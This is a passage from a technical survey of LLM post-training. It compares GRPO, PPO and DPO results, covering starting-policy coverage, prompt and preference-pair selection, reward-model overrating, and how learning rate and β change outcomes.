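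*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) shows how sharp the threshold can be. The task was to apply a sequence of two simple operations to a five-digit string: rotating the digits by one place, and adding 3 to the first digit. Fine-tuning trained three small models on each operation separately, plus 0, 100 or 300 examples of the two combined. All the models then received the same GRPO training on combined problems. The table gives the percentage solved in one attempt, before and after GRPO.

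| Combined examples | Qwen3 1.7B | Gemma 3 1B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 47.6 | 0 → 0 |
| 100 | 6.4 → 45.2 | 54.8 → 97.9 | 4.6 → 31.1 |
| 300 | 75.1 → 98.8 | 96.0 → 98.9 | 19.2 → 86.8 |

Without combined examples, every model performed each operation almost perfectly but solved none of the 150 test problems in 64 attempts, and two of the models learned nothing from GRPO. A hundred combined examples were enough to get training started. As more were added, Qwen3's gain from GRPO rose from 0 to 38.8 points and then fell to 23.7. The AIME experiment of Clay and colleagues showed the same rise and fall, with partial credit helping the ordinary policy most. Gemma did learn from GRPO without combined examples, but Qu found that it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training prompts at least once in 64 attempts. That was apparently enough for training to work, even though Gemma had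 solved none of the test problems.

GRPO also expanded the range of problems these models could solve, raising pass@64 from 18.0% to 48.2% for Qwen3 with 100 examples. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports gains at both pass@1 and pass@32 when reinforcement learning starts directly from a pretraining checkpoint. It suggests that gains are limited to pass@1 when fine-tuning has already shown the model solutions to the same questions.

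The evidence that training gives new capabilities to agents, which use tools over several steps, is weaker than the papers' main claims suggest. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a 7B model to answer questions that need two searches, the second depending on the result of the first. Given 64 attempts, the trained model solved 81 of 100 problems and the base model 77. The trained model solved five problems that the base model missed and missed one that the base model solved, a split that chance alone would produce about a fifth of the time. *KARL* (2026) reports that its trained agent did better in two attempts than its base model did in sixteen, and calls this evidence of new capability. But raising the success rate on every problem from 5% to 40% would have the same effect, and a base model with a 5% success rate can already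 solve each problem occasionally.

Most of these results are compatible. When the base model can already solve nearly every problem it will be able to solve after training, training mainly changes how often it solves them. When it has the necessary skills and occasionally combines them, training can expand the range of problems it solves. When it never succeeds, pass-or-fail rewards don't help.

It is unclear how much of this applies to preferences. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that optimizing rewards or preferences close to a reference model mainly reweights responses the model could already give. That seems right for a short run with a strong KL penalty. In a longer run, graded scores may let the policy improve in stages, because each slightly better response becomes common and makes the next one likely enough to sample.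 Chat prompts also usually have many good answers, so coverage is probably a problem less often than in competition mathematics.

### What does a policy lose by learning from fixed pairs?

DPO doesn't need the policy to generate good responses, since the dataset supplies them. It still tends to do worse than training on fresh samples from the policy. This is odd because a reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the pairs it was trained on, and sampling from the policy doesn't add any.

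*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* proves that DPO and the two-stage method produce the same policies under ideal optimization if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of reward functions. It then tests this prediction on summarization preferences. The reward model starts from the same checkpoint as the policy and learns from the same pairs. In the online version, the policy generates 25 summaries per prompt, the reward model ranks them, and DPO trains on the highest- and lowest-ranked summaries. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the policy's summary to a human-written one.

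| Training | 1.4B policy | 2.8B policy |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| DPO on the fixed pairs | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| DPO, two passes | 52.2% | not reported |
| Online DPO from the fine-tuned policy | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO from the DPO policy | 59.3% | 59.4% |

For the 1.4B policy, a second pass over the pairs added 2.5 points. Training a reward model on the same pairs and then continuing online from the DPO policy added 9.6 points with no new labels. The loss was the same throughout and depends only on which summary ranked higher, so reward variance can't explain the difference.

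The paper's explanation is that judging a summary is easier than writing one. If a fairly simple rule separates good summaries from bad, a reward model can learn it from a modest number of pairs. The online stage then considers only policies that are best under some simple rule, whereas DPO searches all policies, including many that fit the pairs for complicated and accidental reasons. The paper presents evidence against several other explanations, such as better regularization or the wider range of training responses, but acknowledges that it can't rule them out. If its explanation is right, the advantage of online training should shrink on tasks where judging is as hard as writing.

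### When one of the models can't represent the target

The equivalence result assumes that both models can express the same things. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) analyzes what happens when one of them can't express the right answer, even with unlimited data and perfect optimization. "Two-stage" here means training a reward model and then a policy.

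| Can the reward model represent the true reward? | Can the policy represent the best policy? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Two-stage and DPO are both optimal |
| Yes | No | Two-stage finds the best available policy, DPO may not |
| No | Yes | DPO is optimal, two-stage may not be |
| No | No | Depends on the models |

In the second row, the policy lacks the capacity to represent the target, so no prompts, labels or rewards can get it there. A reward model can still lead it to the best policy it can represent, but online DPO doesn't reliably close the gap. In the last row, online DPO can beat both of the other methods if the reward model and the policy have the same limitations.

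In a separate result on limited data, Shi and colleagues construct a simple task where the true reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. With $n$ samples, DPO's error is at least of order $d/n$, while a reward model can get its error down to order $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$. With 10,000 features, of which 10 matter, and 100,000 samples, these are 0.1 and 0.03, ignoring constants. This supports the idea that the reward is easier to learn than the policy. But $d/n$ shrinks faster as data grows, and in this example it is the smaller of the two beyond about 1.1 million samples, so the result gives the two-stage method no guaranteed advantage on very large datasets.

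### Raising the starting point

The direct remedy for poor coverage is to show the policy good responses before relying on it to find them. Yue and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned on a stronger model's reasoning beat its base model at every number of attempts. A few examples may be enough. For each of five models, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, identified the problems it could barely solve, or just failed to solve, in 256 attempts. They fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 of these problems, ran GRPO, and repeated the cycle three times. Pass@256 on mathematics rose by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, while GRPO without the teacher lowered it by 0.5. Because the new solutions came from a teacher, this method gets around the limit that Yue and colleagues describe without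 contradicting their finding.

Chen, Gao and Wu (2026), in *CoScale-RL*, argue that one solution per problem is often too few. They estimate that if a policy solves a problem 0.1% of the time, a stable update needs at least 10,000 samples of that problem. They add solutions to the fine-tuning data until the policy solves the problem at least 5% of the time, then start reinforcement learning, with more samples for the problems that need them. They tested this on a 0.5B model, using about 30,000 solutions to 4,700 problems in probability and combinatorics, and compared it with a model trained on 32,000 problems with one solution each.

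| Model | MATH-500 subset | OpenMathReasoning subset |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 24.7% | 2.6% |
| One solution per problem | 17.9% | 2.5% |
| One solution per problem, then GRPO | 16.7% | 5.6% |
| Several solutions per problem | 23.2% | 4.3% |
| Several solutions, then the full recipe | 40.7% | 14.2% |

Before reinforcement learning, neither fine-tuned model scores much better than the original, and both score worse on MATH-500. Afterward, their scores are far apart. The cross differences of 18.7 and 6.8 points overstate how strongly extra solutions and reinforcement learning complement each other, because the full recipe also drew more samples per problem and merged several separately trained policies. The improvement was also narrow, since the full recipe scored 6.8% on a general reasoning test, compared with 8.4% for the GRPO model.

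Fine-tuning can also reduce coverage. When Zhai and colleagues fine-tuned their agent on expert solutions to the same 200 training problems, it solved 73 of the two-search questions with 64 attempts at each, four fewer than the base model. Training loss is also an unreliable guide to which checkpoint to start from. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that, on a graph-reasoning task, a model's coverage sometimes got worse while its fit to the training distribution kept improving. A team choosing between checkpoints should sample from each one many times and compare the best responses.

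### Signs of a policy-limited run

The same sampling can show whether the starting policy is the limit. A team can draw perhaps 64 responses from that policy for each of a few hundred prompts and have a trusted judge pick the best, ideally with a person making the final choice. The judge should not be the reward model used in training, because the response it scores highest may be one it overrates. If even the best responses are poor, a better reward model won't help, and the team needs demonstrations or a stronger model. If they are clearly better than what the trained policy writes, the limit is probably the reward model, the prompts or the training settings.

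A policy may have good average coverage but almost no coverage on the prompts that matter. The team should therefore count the prompts with no acceptable response. The count should include training prompts, since Gemma's rare successes occurred on those.

For problems with known solutions, Qu proposes also giving the policy the first few steps of a good answer to see whether it can finish. If it can, it has the skills but doesn't combine them unaided, so a few complete examples may be enough. If it still fails, it probably lacks one of the skills, and reinforcement learning is unlikely to supply it. Larger and better policies also often gain less from training, so a small gain alone doesn't show poor coverage.

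## When are the prompts or preference pairs the limit?

A policy that can write good answers may still stop improving because it has learned all it can from its training data. The limit may be the prompts used in PPO and GRPO, the preference pairs used to train the reward model, or the pairs used in DPO, which have to supply both the judgments and the responses.

Extra preference pairs should improve the reward model slowly but fairly steadily, in line with the scaling law for comparisons. The effect of adding prompts or DPO pairs is less predictable. They can do nothing or even harm the model, depending on the policy and reward model they are used with.

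### Prompts that produce no update

When a program marks each answer right or wrong, GRPO learns from a prompt only if its group of responses contains both outcomes. If the policy solves the prompt with probability $p$, a group of $G$ responses contains both with probability

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

With 8 responses per prompt, the chance that a group contains both successes and failures is 99% at a success rate of 0.5, 34% at 0.95 and 8% at 0.01. In every other group, all responses succeed or all fail, so only the KL penalty changes the policy. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) trained a model on 190 problems that the model had solved either every time or never in 512 attempts, and found that the KL term dominated the updates.

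Such prompts can make up much of a dataset. When Chang and colleagues prepared questions for their search agent, the policy attempted each one eight times. It always solved 31.4% of them and never solved 15.5%, so nearly half would have produced no update. The team kept only the questions solved one to three times, which left about 2,200. They had already dropped roughly a quarter of the original questions because the policy could answer them without searching. Training on those questions might have produced updates, but it would have rewarded answering from memory.

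A filter has to suit the group size. Chang and colleagues removed problems from their coding stage if the policy solved them in all four test attempts, but kept those it never solved. This makes sense because they trained with groups of 64. If the policy has a 5% chance of solving a problem, it will fail all four test attempts 81% of the time, but 96% of groups of 64 will contain both successes and failures.

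Which prompts are useful also changes as the policy improves. *Train at Moving Edge* (2026) found that selecting prompts by their past results becomes less effective as training proceeds. Chang and colleagues therefore filtered prompts continuously in their reasoning stage, so problems that were too hard at first could enter training later.

Avoiding uniform groups saves compute, but it may not improve the final model. In *ThinkPrior*, Sha, Zhai and Zhao (2026) used a 3B model's success rates to predict which mathematics problems would give a 7B policy mixed results. Over sixteen runs, this cut the share of uniform groups in the first ten steps by 55% compared with the same selector without the predictions. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by only 0.7 points, with a confidence interval from −2.2 to 3.5. The 7B policy was a Qwen2.5-Math model, and Baroian and Berger (2026) warn in *Prompt replay*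 against relying on that family alone because it can respond to spurious rewards. With other models, they found that reusing prompts with success rates near 0.5 sped up early gains.

Selection can't help with prompts that the policy never solves, as *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) points out, and these may matter most. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained an 8B model to decide whether an assistant should speak or stay silent in a group conversation. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model scored 0.536 before GRPO, and 0.520 and 0.549 after training with two different rewards. These differences are within the variation between runs. On many prompts, every sampled response made the same wrong choice. More varied samples and longer training increased the effective gradient by an estimated five to ten times, but the score didn't improve, apparently because the prompts that produced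 updates weren't the ones the policy needed to learn from.

### Prompts that the reward model can't score

With a learned reward model, almost every prompt produces an update, but the update may go in the wrong direction.

*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes such a case at ByteDance. The team had one million prompts and collected five million more. A policy with about 25 billion parameters, trained with PPO on all six million, averaged 37.7 on the team's tests, the same as a policy trained on the original million.

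The likely reason was that the reward model overrated many responses to the new prompts. For most tasks, this model compared each response with a reference and gave it a score from 0 to 1, where 0.5 meant the two were equally good. For reasoning tasks, the reference was a known answer. For other tasks, it was the best of several responses from the starting policy, as chosen by another reward model. Responses to about 90% of the new prompts scored above 0.5, so they seemed better than their references. When the team read the responses, they found that many were worse than the reference but contained patterns that inflated the score. This problem was more common and more severe at higher scores.

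Their method, Pre-PPO, therefore selects the lowest-scoring prompts. The team adjusted the scores for differences between subjects, kept the lowest-scoring 10% of the new prompts (about 500,000), added them to the original million and trained again. A low score here means only that the response falls short of a good reference, which leaves room for improvement, so selecting these prompts is consistent with dropping prompts that the policy never solves.

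Shen and colleagues also changed the order of training, starting with coding prompts alone, gradually adding mathematics, and then using the full mixture. Unit tests and known answers are harder to exploit than a comparison with a model-chosen reference. Test scores rose throughout training on tasks checked by programs. They rose until about step 2,800 and then fell on tasks with known answers, and began falling earlier, at about step 2,100, on tasks with model-chosen references. Starting with code and mathematics lets the policy improve on them before the weaker rewards make it worse. The team also suspects that these tasks teach finer distinctions, because without a known answer their reward model gave clearly different scores only to responses with very different wording.

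Together, the two changes raised the 25B policy's average from 37.7 to 38.8 and a policy with about 150 billion parameters from 49.7 to 50.8. On a harder test set, the larger policy improved from 34.0 to 35.4. Human evaluators' scores for it rose from 64.4 to 67.6. Most of the improvement came from the choice of prompts, since Pre-PPO alone raised the larger policy's score on the harder tests to 35.1. The new order added 0.3 points overall, and about 1 point each in coding and in science and mathematics.

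When the team kept 20% or 50% of the new prompts instead of 10%, performance fell noticeably. They conclude that good prompts are scarce, which is plausible because each larger selection adds prompts with higher and more suspicious scores. But larger selections also raised the share of new prompts in the training set, from about a third at 10% to 71% at 50%, so the new sources themselves may have caused the drop. A run with a random 10% would have helped separate these explanations. In another test, restoring the mathematics and logic prompts that the filter had removed helped slightly, so a high score seems to be a bad sign mainly when the reward model has no known answer to check against.

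Chang and colleagues met a similar limit in the preference stage of *Rufus-Air*. They set aside the HelpSteer3 prompts. They also excluded instruction-following and agentic prompts because their reward model couldn't reliably judge whether a response met complex constraints. They had plenty of public prompts, but the reward model limited how many they could use, so more prompts of the same kinds wouldn't have helped. The SEAM filter applies the same idea to individual prompts.

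Training on all of HH-RLHF harmed coding and instruction following, so Chang and colleagues removed the roughly 36,000 of its 112,000 examples that had missing, empty or otherwise degenerate responses.

### How far can a few hundred prompts go?

In *Learning from Less*, Bauer, Walshe and colleagues (2026) trained a 4B model with GRPO on 100, 200 or 500 examples of three kinds of generated problem. They rated difficulty by how many of ten other models solved each problem. The "easy" training sets contained only problems that at least two thirds of those models solved, while the "mixed" sets had equal shares of easy, medium and hard problems. All test sets were mixed. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

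| Training set | Before training | 100 examples | 200 examples | 500 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, easy | 31.3 | 21.9 | 40.0 | 44.2 |
| Counting, mixed | 31.3 | 44.2 | 43.4 | 35.5 |
| Graphs, easy | 29.4 | 33.3 | 32.9 | 36.5 |
| Graphs, mixed | 29.4 | 29.1 | 32.7 | 34.0 |
| Spatial, easy | 26.1 | 49.9 | 56.7 | 53.1 |
| Spatial, mixed | 26.1 | 56.6 | 54.3 | 55.7 |

In counting, 100 mixed examples worked as well as 500 easy ones, which Bauer and colleagues describe as a fivefold gain in sample efficiency. That figure is fragile because each combination had a single run, and the run with 100 easy examples became unstable partway through. With 200 easy examples, the model was also only 4.2 points behind, or about eight of the 200 test questions.

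On graph problems, the easy sets gave better results than the mixed sets at every size. The mixed sets contained larger graphs, which need longer answers, and the model often ran out of tokens before finishing. The harder problems might have been more useful with a higher token limit.

In mixed counting, the score dropped from 44.2% to 35.5% when the number of examples rose from 100 to 500, but the limit was probably the number of training steps rather than the quality of the extra examples. All the counting runs had 300 steps, so the policy saw each example about a fifth as often in the larger set, and scores on held-out problems were still rising when training stopped.

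*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) held the total amount of training on math problems fixed while varying how often it repeated the same problems. Performance depended mainly on the number of training steps, and moderate repetition did little harm. Bauer and colleagues cite a figure of up to 25 passes. This may help explain why Hou and colleagues gained so little from most of their 200,000 prompts.

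### What makes a pair useful for DPO?

Researchers disagree about whether DPO needs excellent preferred responses, a large gap between the two responses, or fresh responses from the policy itself. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive the policy that minimizes the DPO loss when the preferred and rejected responses are drawn independently:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

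$\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the distributions of preferred and rejected responses in the dataset. Suppose one style of response is twice as common among the preferred responses as among the rejected ones, while another is equally common in both. At $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of the first style over the second by $2^{10}$, or 1,024. Real training usually stops far short of this, but the formula shows how DPO can make a policy favor a trait much more strongly than the preferred responses do, whether the trait is a matter of quality or only of style.

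*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with a model that averaged 5.9 bold section headings per response. Training it with DPO to prefer responses with three headings over those with two raised the average to 81.1, while fine-tuning it to imitate the three-heading responses lowered the average to 4.4.

Geng and colleagues applied the same approach to response quality, training an 8B policy to prefer a 3B model's responses over a 1.5B model's. The policy's average over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, although the 3B model averaged 57.5. Training on the Tülu 3 dataset, which used much stronger models to write and judge responses, gave 63.0. Across 21 pairings of models, results improved as the quality gap between the paired responses grew to about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, then leveled off. Better preferred responses helped until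 they were about as good as the policy's own.

Pan and colleagues started from the same 8B policy but concluded that the quality of the preferred response matters most. Improving the preferred responses raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate by 7.1 to 8.7 points when the quality gap between preferred and rejected responses stayed about the same. Widening that gap without changing the preferred responses added only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

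These results may conflict less than they seem to. The gaps that Pan and colleagues compared may already have been large enough. Their best preferred responses were also far better than the policy's own, since imitating them without any rejected responses raised the win rate from 12.7% to 35.8%. Their conclusion also depends on the test, since the better preferred responses added only 0.7 and 2.8 points on GSM8K. Strong preferred responses don't seem to be essential even on AlpacaEval 2. With the 3B model's responses, the policy of Geng and colleagues reached 36.1%, about the same as the best result from the matching experiments of Pan and colleagues (36.5%), although the prompts were different.

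A pair therefore seems to need both a good enough preferred response and a clear gap between the two responses, and improving one helps little if the other is lacking. In *Olmo 3* (2025), replacing the models that generated responses for an older dataset with better ones brought no improvement, probably because the preferred and rejected responses were now both good. Deliberately making the rejected responses worse then produced data that clearly beat the old dataset. Someone who had tested only the better generators might have concluded that response quality didn't matter.

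A large gap can also come from the wrong features. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, consider datasets in which one model always writes the preferred response and another always writes the rejected one. If the two models use some stylistic feature with probabilities $p_c$ and $p_r$, a classifier that sees only that feature can identify the preferred response with accuracy

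$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,|p_c - p_r|$$

For example, if the larger model uses headings in 80% of its responses and the smaller one in 30%, headings alone predict the right label 75% of the time. More pairs from the same two models won't fix this. In their experiments, a 1B policy gained 4.8 points on average when trained on responses from many models labeled by a judge, but lost 0.1 points when trained on data from single pairs of models. Adding more generators without a judge recovered part of the difference for most policies. Geng and colleagues used single pairs to match the results of multi-model data on two other policies, so the problem probably depends on which models write the responses.

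For reasoning tasks, correct labels matter less than expected. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an 8B model on pairs with every combination of right and wrong answers. Mathematics accuracy rose from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%, even when the preferred answer was wrong and the rejected one was right. The 5,000 pairs with the largest gaps in reasoning quality worked at least as well as all 16,500. Using stronger models to write the preferred solutions improved results in science and code but hardly changed them in mathematics. However, the same weak model wrote every rejected solution, so a wider gap always came with a better preferred solution, and this comparison can't separate their effects.

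Fresh responses can help too, but they don't make up for poor preferred ones. Pan and colleagues replaced 10% of their data with pairs whose rejected responses came from the policy. This raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 34.5% to 39.4% when the preferred responses were good, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% when they were poor. The gain was 3.0 points larger with good preferred responses, and it was also larger in log-odds, so freshness and the quality of the preferred response are complements on this test.

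*CroCo* (2026) found a larger effect when it replaced all the responses. A 9B policy improved in 10 of 14 settings when trained on its own responses, but gained at most 1.7 points, and often nothing, when trained on a 3B model's responses. The paper attributes the difference to the source of the responses rather than their quality, although the smaller model's responses may also have been worse.

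When responses are sampled from the current policy, choosing among them carefully may add little. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared random pairs with pairs selected using the policy's own uncertainty during online DPO. Selection did not consistently improve win rate and made each round take about 20 times as long, though it did prevent some runs of a 2B policy from collapsing.

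### Too few prompts, or the wrong ones?

A team can test whether it has too few prompts by training on a random quarter of them for the same number of steps. If the policy ends up just as good, more prompts of the same kind probably won't help. If it ends up worse, the team may need more prompts. Another sign of too few prompts is that the policy's reward keeps rising on the training prompts but levels off on new prompts of the same kind.

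If the number of prompts isn't the problem, the team can keep it fixed and change the mixture. With right-or-wrong rewards, the change to make depends on the prompts whose sampled answers all get the same reward. If most of these prompts get only correct answers, the policy needs harder prompts. If most get only wrong answers, even better-chosen prompts may not be enough, and the policy may need demonstrations or partial credit.

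With a learned reward model, the team should read the highest-scoring responses for each type of prompt, as Shen and colleagues did. If those responses are poor, the prompts are unsuitable for that reward model but may work with a better one. Scoring the same responses with a stronger judge can show whether a better reward model would make the prompts usable.

For DPO, the team can train a simple classifier to predict which response in each pair is preferred from surface features such as length, headings and bullet points. If the classifier does well, responses from a wider range of models are likely to help more than extra pairs from the same source. High accuracy doesn't prove there is a problem, because better responses may be longer or better organized. Comparing preferred and rejected responses of similar length and format can show whether any difference in quality remains.

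## When are the training settings the limit?

A team can have a good starting policy, an accurate reward model and suitable data, and still get a poor model because the learning rate is wrong. The cause is easy to misdiagnose because bad settings and bad inputs produce similarly low scores.

### What each setting does

The learning rate controls how far each update moves the policy's parameters. If it is too low, the KL divergence hardly changes and the run ends before the policy has learned much. If it is too high, the updates overshoot, and the policy can end up worse than it started.

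In PPO and GRPO, the KL coefficient β penalizes distance from the reference policy. In DPO, it determines how far the policy has to move before a pair stops affecting training. To bring the loss on one pair down to 0.13, the policy must raise the preferred response's log-probability by 50 more than the rejected one's if β is 0.04, but by 200 more if β is 0.01.

Whether a KL penalty helps can depend on how hard the prompts are for the base model. On math problems that the base model solved 30–60% of the time, *IsoCompute Playbook* reports the best results with a KL penalty and an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for varied output. On problems that the base model solved at most once in 16 attempts, both terms made training unstable, and removing them raised the reward.

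The batch size is the number of responses behind each update. A larger batch averages out more noise, but a fixed supply of responses then allows fewer updates, so each one has to be larger. For Adam, the usual optimizer, a common rule raises the learning rate $\eta$ with the square root of the batch size $B$:

$$\eta(B) = \eta_0\sqrt{B/B_0}$$

$\eta_0$ is a learning rate that works at batch size $B_0$. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, tested the rule by training a 30B model on mathematics with GRPO. With the rule, batches of 512 to 8,192 responses gave about the same progress per response, but batches above 8,192 did not. When they doubled the batch from 1,024 to 2,048 without changing the learning rate, the policy needed 67% more responses to reach the same score. Testing only that combination would suggest that larger batches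 waste data. With the learning rate adjusted, larger batches cut training time by up to 29%, because the hardware is more efficient when it generates many responses at once.

With a fixed batch size, giving GRPO more responses to compare per prompt means using fewer prompts. This tradeoff seems to matter little within a moderate range. Li and colleagues got similar learning curves from 128 prompts with 8 responses each and 64 prompts with 16 each. Training for more updates uses up more of the KL budget that the preference data can support.

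### How much can two settings change a DPO run?

Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, measured this for five Qwen3 models with 0.6B to 14B parameters. They fine-tuned each model on the same demonstrations, then ran DPO on 258,622 preference pairs from Dolci, a dataset from the Olmo project. They tried 10 to 18 combinations of learning rate and β per model, nine of which were the same for every model. They evaluated the resulting models on four chat benchmarks judged by a language model and on seven other tests.

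At 4B, the best and worst of 16 combinations of training settings were about 295 Elo points apart, so the best policy would beat the worst in 84.5% of comparisons. DPO improved on the starting policy by 176 points, a win rate of 73.3%. If that figure refers to the best combination, the worst one produced a policy about 119 points below the starting policy, which it would lose to in about two out of three comparisons. The learning rate and β each varied by a factor of eight, which is not an extreme range.

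The best settings also depended on the test. At 8B, the best learning rate for the chat benchmarks was $4\times10^{-7}$, while the best for the other tests was ten times higher. Rankings of the combinations were fairly consistent across the chat benchmarks, with average correlations between 0.47 and 0.84 depending on model size. Rankings across the other seven tests were barely correlated, which is unsurprising because those tests measure such different abilities.

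Validation loss, the DPO loss on held-out pairs, was a poor guide to the best combination. Mahadik and colleagues scored each choice by its regret, which is 0 for the best available combination and 1 for the worst. Choosing the combination with the lowest validation loss gave an average regret of 0.53 over all eleven tests, roughly what a random choice would give if the scores were evenly spread. At 0.6B, the combination with the lowest validation loss was the worst one for chat.

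Part of the trouble is that the loss depends directly on β. A policy that has moved the two responses in a pair 50 apart in log-probability has a loss of 0.47 if β is 0.01 and 0.13 if β is 0.04, although it ranks them identically. But comparing learning rates at the same β didn't solve the problem, since the correlation between lower loss and better scores still ranged from −0.67 to 0.67 across the five sizes. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) argues that DPO's loss does not correspond to win rate, and recommends choosing checkpoints by other measures.

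### Do good settings carry over?

Among the nine shared combinations, a learning rate of $4\times10^{-6}$ with β at 0.01 was the best at both 0.6B and 1.7B. At 4B it was almost the worst, with a regret of 0.997, while at 8B its regret was only 0.29. Halving the learning rate at 4B, with β unchanged, gave the best result of the nine. Such large changes may be partly luck, because each combination was trained only once.

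The chat rankings of the nine combinations were similar for the two smallest models and similar among the three largest, but every correlation between a ranking from one group and a ranking from the other was negative. This wider pattern is harder to attribute to chance. Tuning on a very small model to save money may therefore be worse than not tuning at all. The evaluation was also unreliable at 0.6B, because two judges ranked the combinations in conflicting orders.

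*Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) reports similar problems with two variants of DPO that use response ratings. With a 7B model, changing one setting by a factor of 100 moved the AlpacaEval win rate from 2.4% to 23.5%. The best value of another setting was 20 times smaller for a 1.7B model than for the 7B model.

Mahadik and colleagues repeated the nine shared combinations on UltraFeedback to see whether settings carry over between datasets. The table gives the best learning rate (in millionths) and β, judged on all eleven tests. The last two columns give the regret from using one dataset's best settings on the other.

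| Model | Best for Dolci | Best for UltraFeedback | Dolci settings on UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback settings on Dolci |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4, β = 0.01 | 4, β = 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1.7B | 4, β = 0.01 | 4, β = 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 4B | 2, β = 0.01 | 4, β = 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 8B | 1, β = 0.01 | 4, β = 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 14B | 1, β = 0.01 | 4, β = 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Most of these values lie at the edge of the shared range, so the true best settings may be further out.

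### New inputs at old settings

Suppose a team with an 8B policy has tuned its settings on Dolci and wants to try UltraFeedback. If it kept the old settings, it would get the worst of the nine results and might well decide that UltraFeedback was useless. A team switching from UltraFeedback to Dolci would make the same mistake about Dolci.

Dataset and settings are therefore complements here on any scale of measurement, because the same change of settings hurts on one dataset and helps on the other. Comparing the best settings for each dataset exaggerates such interactions, since they would often differ by chance alone. But by chance, one dataset's best settings would rank last of nine on the other dataset only about one time in nine, and they ranked last in both directions at both 8B and 14B.

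The length of the run may be part of the reason, along with the content of the pairs. UltraFeedback is smaller, so one pass through it took 469 updates, compared with 2,031 for Dolci, and a shorter run may need larger steps. Either way, a team faces the same risk, because adding or removing data usually changes the length of the run too.

A fair comparison requires tuning the settings separately for each candidate. Ivison and colleagues did this with the KL coefficient when they compared reward models of different sizes. For methods like DPO, *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) tries several learning rates at each of six or more values of β and keeps the best one for each β.

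Short runs reduce the training this takes. After 600 of the 2,031 updates on Dolci, about 30% of the run, the ranking of the combinations already had a correlation of 0.85 to 0.90 with the final ranking for the three smallest models, 0.76 at 8B and 0.63 at 14B. At 4B, the combination leading at that point also finished first. Training nine combinations this far takes as much training as 2.7 full runs, and finishing the best two brings the total to 4.1, compared with nine for finishing them all.

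The cutoff needs some margin, though, because with UltraFeedback at 1.7B, the correlation for chat was only 0.08 after 20% of the run and 0.72 after 30%. These checkpoints came from runs whose learning rate declined over the full length, so a team should pause full-length runs rather than compress the schedule into a short one.

Adaptive search methods, which use earlier results to decide what to try next, need a larger budget to beat random search. Mahadik and colleagues simulated four of them. With the equivalent of two full training runs, none did detectably better than random search. With about 16, the most consistent method did better under all four ways of estimating results between the tested settings.

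### A small model where the settings hardly mattered

Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 to judge whether two Quora questions mean the same thing. They varied the learning rate between $5\times10^{-6}$ and $2\times10^{-5}$, and β between 0.1 and 0.5. Accuracy stayed close to 89.7%, changing by only about 0.1 percentage points.

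The settings had little to affect, since even in the best run DPO raised accuracy only from 89.87% to 90.05%. Each prompt had two possible answers, and the preferred one was always the correct label, so DPO largely repeated what the model had already learned in fine-tuning. Feng and Yang's loss, as written, also omits the reference policy, so β doesn't limit how far the policy moves. The settings they chose gave 89.75% in the sweep and 90.05% in a later experiment, a larger difference than any between settings.

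This result fits the larger study better than it first appears to. At 4B, DPO changed the policy's chat behavior substantially, so it could go well or badly. If a team's preference stage barely changes evaluation results at any reasonable setting, the team can probably stop tuning and look for the bottleneck elsewhere.

### A higher final level, or the same level sooner

One setting may beat another because it leads to a better policy or because it gets to the same policy faster. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, separated these effects by fitting a curve to each run:

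$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\mathrm{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

$C$ is the compute used so far in GPU-hours, $R(C)$ is the average success rate on held-out problems, and $R_0$ is the rate at the start. $A$ is the success rate the policy would approach with unlimited compute. $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$ is the compute needed to reach half of the total gain, and $B$ (not the batch size) determines how steeply the curve rises. A choice that raises $A$ improves the eventual policy, while one that changes only $B$ or $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$ affects how soon the gains arrive.

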